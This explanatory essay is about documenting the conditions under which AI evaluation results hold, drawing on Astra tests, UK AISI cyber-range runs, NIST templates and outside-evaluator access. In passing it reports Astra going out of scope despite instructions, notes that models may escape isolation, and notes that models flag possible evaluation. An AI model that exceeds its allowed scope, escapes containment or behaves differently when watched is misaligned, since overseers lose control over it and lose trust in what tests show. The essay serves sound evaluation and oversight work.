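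All four results could be correct. OpenAI's replay used its employees' past coding work, whereas UK AISI built its simulations around a situation in which other models had already misbehaved. A company buying a coding assistant should give more weight to the replay, and a laboratory that plans to run Astra unsupervised on a cyber exercise should give more weight to UK AISI's result. OpenAI's summary, "Astra is better aligned than Sol", is too broad for a table like this unless it comes with conditions.

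OpenAI also measured how realistic its replay was. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one replayed, and asked which was real. The judge picked Astra's replayed record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. This figure depends on which model is the judge. Other laboratories could usefully copy the method, since evaluators usually describe a simulation as "realistic" without giving any figure.

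Testers don't always know every condition of their own test. In a later test, two versions of Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that made this easier than attacking a well-defended company: no human defenders, one Windows protection turned off and no patches from September 2026 or later. UK AISI also reported that a configuration mistake had given the models a better starting position than it intended, so a description of only the planned conditions would have been wrong.

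Other conditions probably held the models back. UK AISI said that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. The newer version's median run took 15.4 hours, so a laboratory that stopped every run at ten hours would have recorded most of these successes as failures. UK AISI has also found that, in general, raising the cap on computation changes how capable an agent appears to be. Operating limits therefore need to include how much time and computation the testers used. Real conditions may be harder or easier for the model than test conditions.

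### NIST's documentation draft and the consortium's cards

Buyers could compare published results much faster if every result came with the conditions under which it holds, listed in the same order. NIST's second zero draft, on documentation, is an attempt at part of this. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) proposes public templates for describing datasets and models, with each field covering one characteristic or a set of related ones. Documentation for a dataset could cover its intended use, design, sources, evaluation and limitations. Documentation for a model would describe the model and how its training and evaluation data affect it.

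NIST proposed to include only fields with broad support and to leave most of the detail on how to fill them in for later, perhaps in a second standard. It asked reviewers which parts should be required, recommended or suggested. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) turned the outline into a full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, and NIST took comments until 16 September. NIST says the draft lists fields that "should or could" appear. ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, so NIST seems to have chosen recommendations.

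That leaves much to developers' goodwill. There is a case for requiring at least the model version, the harness, the active safeguards and the test date, because nobody can interpret a score without them. Recording them also takes little time or money, which answers one objection that NIST's outline anticipates. The outline also mentions that documentation can slow down releases and may reveal trade secrets, and that details of evaluation results may help malicious users. The concerns about trade secrets and malicious users are better reasons to withhold test questions than to withhold the test date.

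NIST also asked reviewers how the templates should incorporate information about testing. A separate record for each test, with its conditions and a link to the exact model version, would be better than the simplest option, a line for each score in the model's documentation. People tend to drop the conditions when they copy a score into a list, as news outlets did when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's score from the other harness.

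The larger gap is that NIST left out systems. A system includes the model and all the software around it, and many of the conditions that changed Astra's results, such as its tools, filters and instructions, belong to the system. NIST reasoned that system documentation isn't ready for a standard because researchers have studied it less thoroughly. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group found several existing research frameworks for documenting systems and asked NIST to say it will take them up in future. It also wanted clearer advice on how organisations should decide what to document first and how they should fit the templates to their size.

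The NIST AI Consortium's group on documentation cards is responsible for cards on systems and tests as well as datasets and models. If the group finishes its templates, the developer could fill in the model card, the customer the system card and the laboratory the test card, so that each describes the part it knows.

### A sample entry

The benefits office might combine the system card and test card for its invented chatbot as follows.

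| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits chatbot 2.3, with the supplier's model of 2 October 2026 |
| Test dates | 9 to 20 November 2026, against the rulebook then in force |
| Harness | County instructions, version 7; one attempt per question |
| Tools | Rulebook search only; no access to case files |
| Safeguards | Topic filter and personal-data filter both on |
| Users and language | Adults asking about their own benefits, in English |
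| Length | Up to ten questions in a conversation |
| Test result | 388 of 400 rulebook questions correct (97%; 95% interval 95% to 98%) |
| Result with residents | 42 of 60 knew what to claim (70%; interval 57% to 80%) |
| Not established | Any success rate in Spanish; households with foster children; appeals; resistance to deliberate attacks |
| Outside these limits | Chatbot gives the telephone number of the benefits line |
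| Retest when | Supplier changes the model; county changes the rules, instructions, tools or filters; more than 5% of a month's conversations fall outside the limits; a monthly check of 200 answers finds 12 or more errors; a year passes |

The row on what the tests did not establish may be the most useful to another county. A county where a third of residents speak Spanish can see that it needs a further test, even though the supplier states in its contract that the chatbot works in both languages. The entry also puts the 70% next to the 97%, so a manager would be less likely to confuse them.

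Some retest triggers are events that the office has to be told about, so its contract would need to require the supplier to announce each change of model. The monthly check is meant to catch unannounced changes.

The threshold of 12 errors is a compromise between catching a higher error rate quickly and avoiding unnecessary retests. If the true error rate is still 3%, a sample of 200 answers will contain about 6 errors on average, and 12 or more will occur by chance in about 2% of months, causing a false alarm every four or five years. If the rate has doubled to 6%, each monthly check has a 54% chance of triggering a retest, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one of three checks will. The office should base the threshold on real conversations once it has some, because residents' questions may be harder than the 400 in the test.

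When one benefit changes, staff can retest by rewriting and rerunning only the questions about that benefit. A new model could change any answer, so it would be worth asking all 400 questions again and then holding a session with residents.

A new product built on a frontier model can be a trigger even if the model stays the same. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. A test of ten-minute tasks would be weak evidence about an agent that runs continuously. Further training by somebody else should be another trigger for a model whose weights anyone can download. UK AISI found that removing hazardous material from the training data of openly available protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it may not survive further training.

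### Can anyone draw limits for a system that answers anything?

Operating limits are easier to set for the benefits office than for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no rulebook and whose users may ask for a poem, a diagnosis and a computer program in one conversation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, says that sources of variation increase each time the scope widens, from a model to a system to several interacting agents.

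One reply is that limits can be stated for a deployment instead of a model. The county can state the conditions under which its own chatbot is safe, and a hospital that also uses Astra can write a different entry, so nobody needs to state conditions that cover every use of Astra. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework for tailor-made assessments takes a similar approach. An organisation can also restrict its deployment to the conditions it has tested. If it has tested only English conversations of up to ten questions, it can end each conversation after the tenth.

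Stating operating limits works well for ordinary errors but much less well for deliberate misuse. A driver has no reason to take a taxi outside its design domain to break it, but an attacker will look for whichever language, prompt or conversation length the tests left out. For misuse, an entry should list the attacks that testers tried and how long they spent, and readers should not assume that attackers will stay within the tested conditions.

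Models can also go outside their limits without the user's help. Astra went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs even when its instructions ruled out using the internet, so the limit in the prompt reduced the problem but did not remove it. Disconnecting the machine from the network would be a stronger limit, though UK AISI warns that this may become less reliable as models get better at escaping isolation. A documentation entry should identify which limits are instructions and which are physical or software barriers.

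Suppliers might also abuse operating limits. A company could advertise a chatbot for "any question, any time" and publish limits so narrow that every embarrassing failure falls outside them. Buyers could guard against this by writing the limits into the contract and checking them against the advertising. If the two don't match, the company needs to run more tests or promise less in its advertising.

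### What outside evaluators need to report

Several AI companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make this access produce useful results. The distinction between access and evidence matters for operating limits because an evaluator may learn exactly when a result holds but be unable to publish it.

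The argument for more access is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, so they can't detect problems during training or internal use. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo Research is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about procedures is correct. The benefits office, for example, couldn't fill in the "safeguards" row by looking at the model alone.

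Apollo Research's tests of Astra also show that access to a model may not produce substantial evidence about it. The company had access to a near-final version for three days and could read its reasoning at high volume for two of them. It found low rates of misbehaviour, but at the highest reasoning effort, 50.6% of Astra's samples contained a mention that it might be under evaluation. Because of these mentions and the short testing time, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction. Readers can interpret the 0.17% figure properly only because OpenAI published this conclusion with it.

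To state operating limits, an outside evaluator would need to be free to publish at least:

- the version, harness and safeguards it tested
- how long it had, and any access it asked for and didn't get
- the conditions it left untested
- whether the developer could change or block the report

None of this requires publishing dangerous test questions or the developer's code. The last item matters because developers sometimes have to approve a report before publication, as OpenAI did with METR's post on Sol.

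GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways for evaluators to escalate what they find. The assessments would start with how developers monitor their internal agents, those agents' permissions, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

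Quarterly reports may also be too slow for some results. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and by 1 December UK AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator who reported on the first version at the end of the quarter might be describing a model that many customers no longer used. Each report would therefore need to list the versions its findings cover and the changes that would make them out of date.
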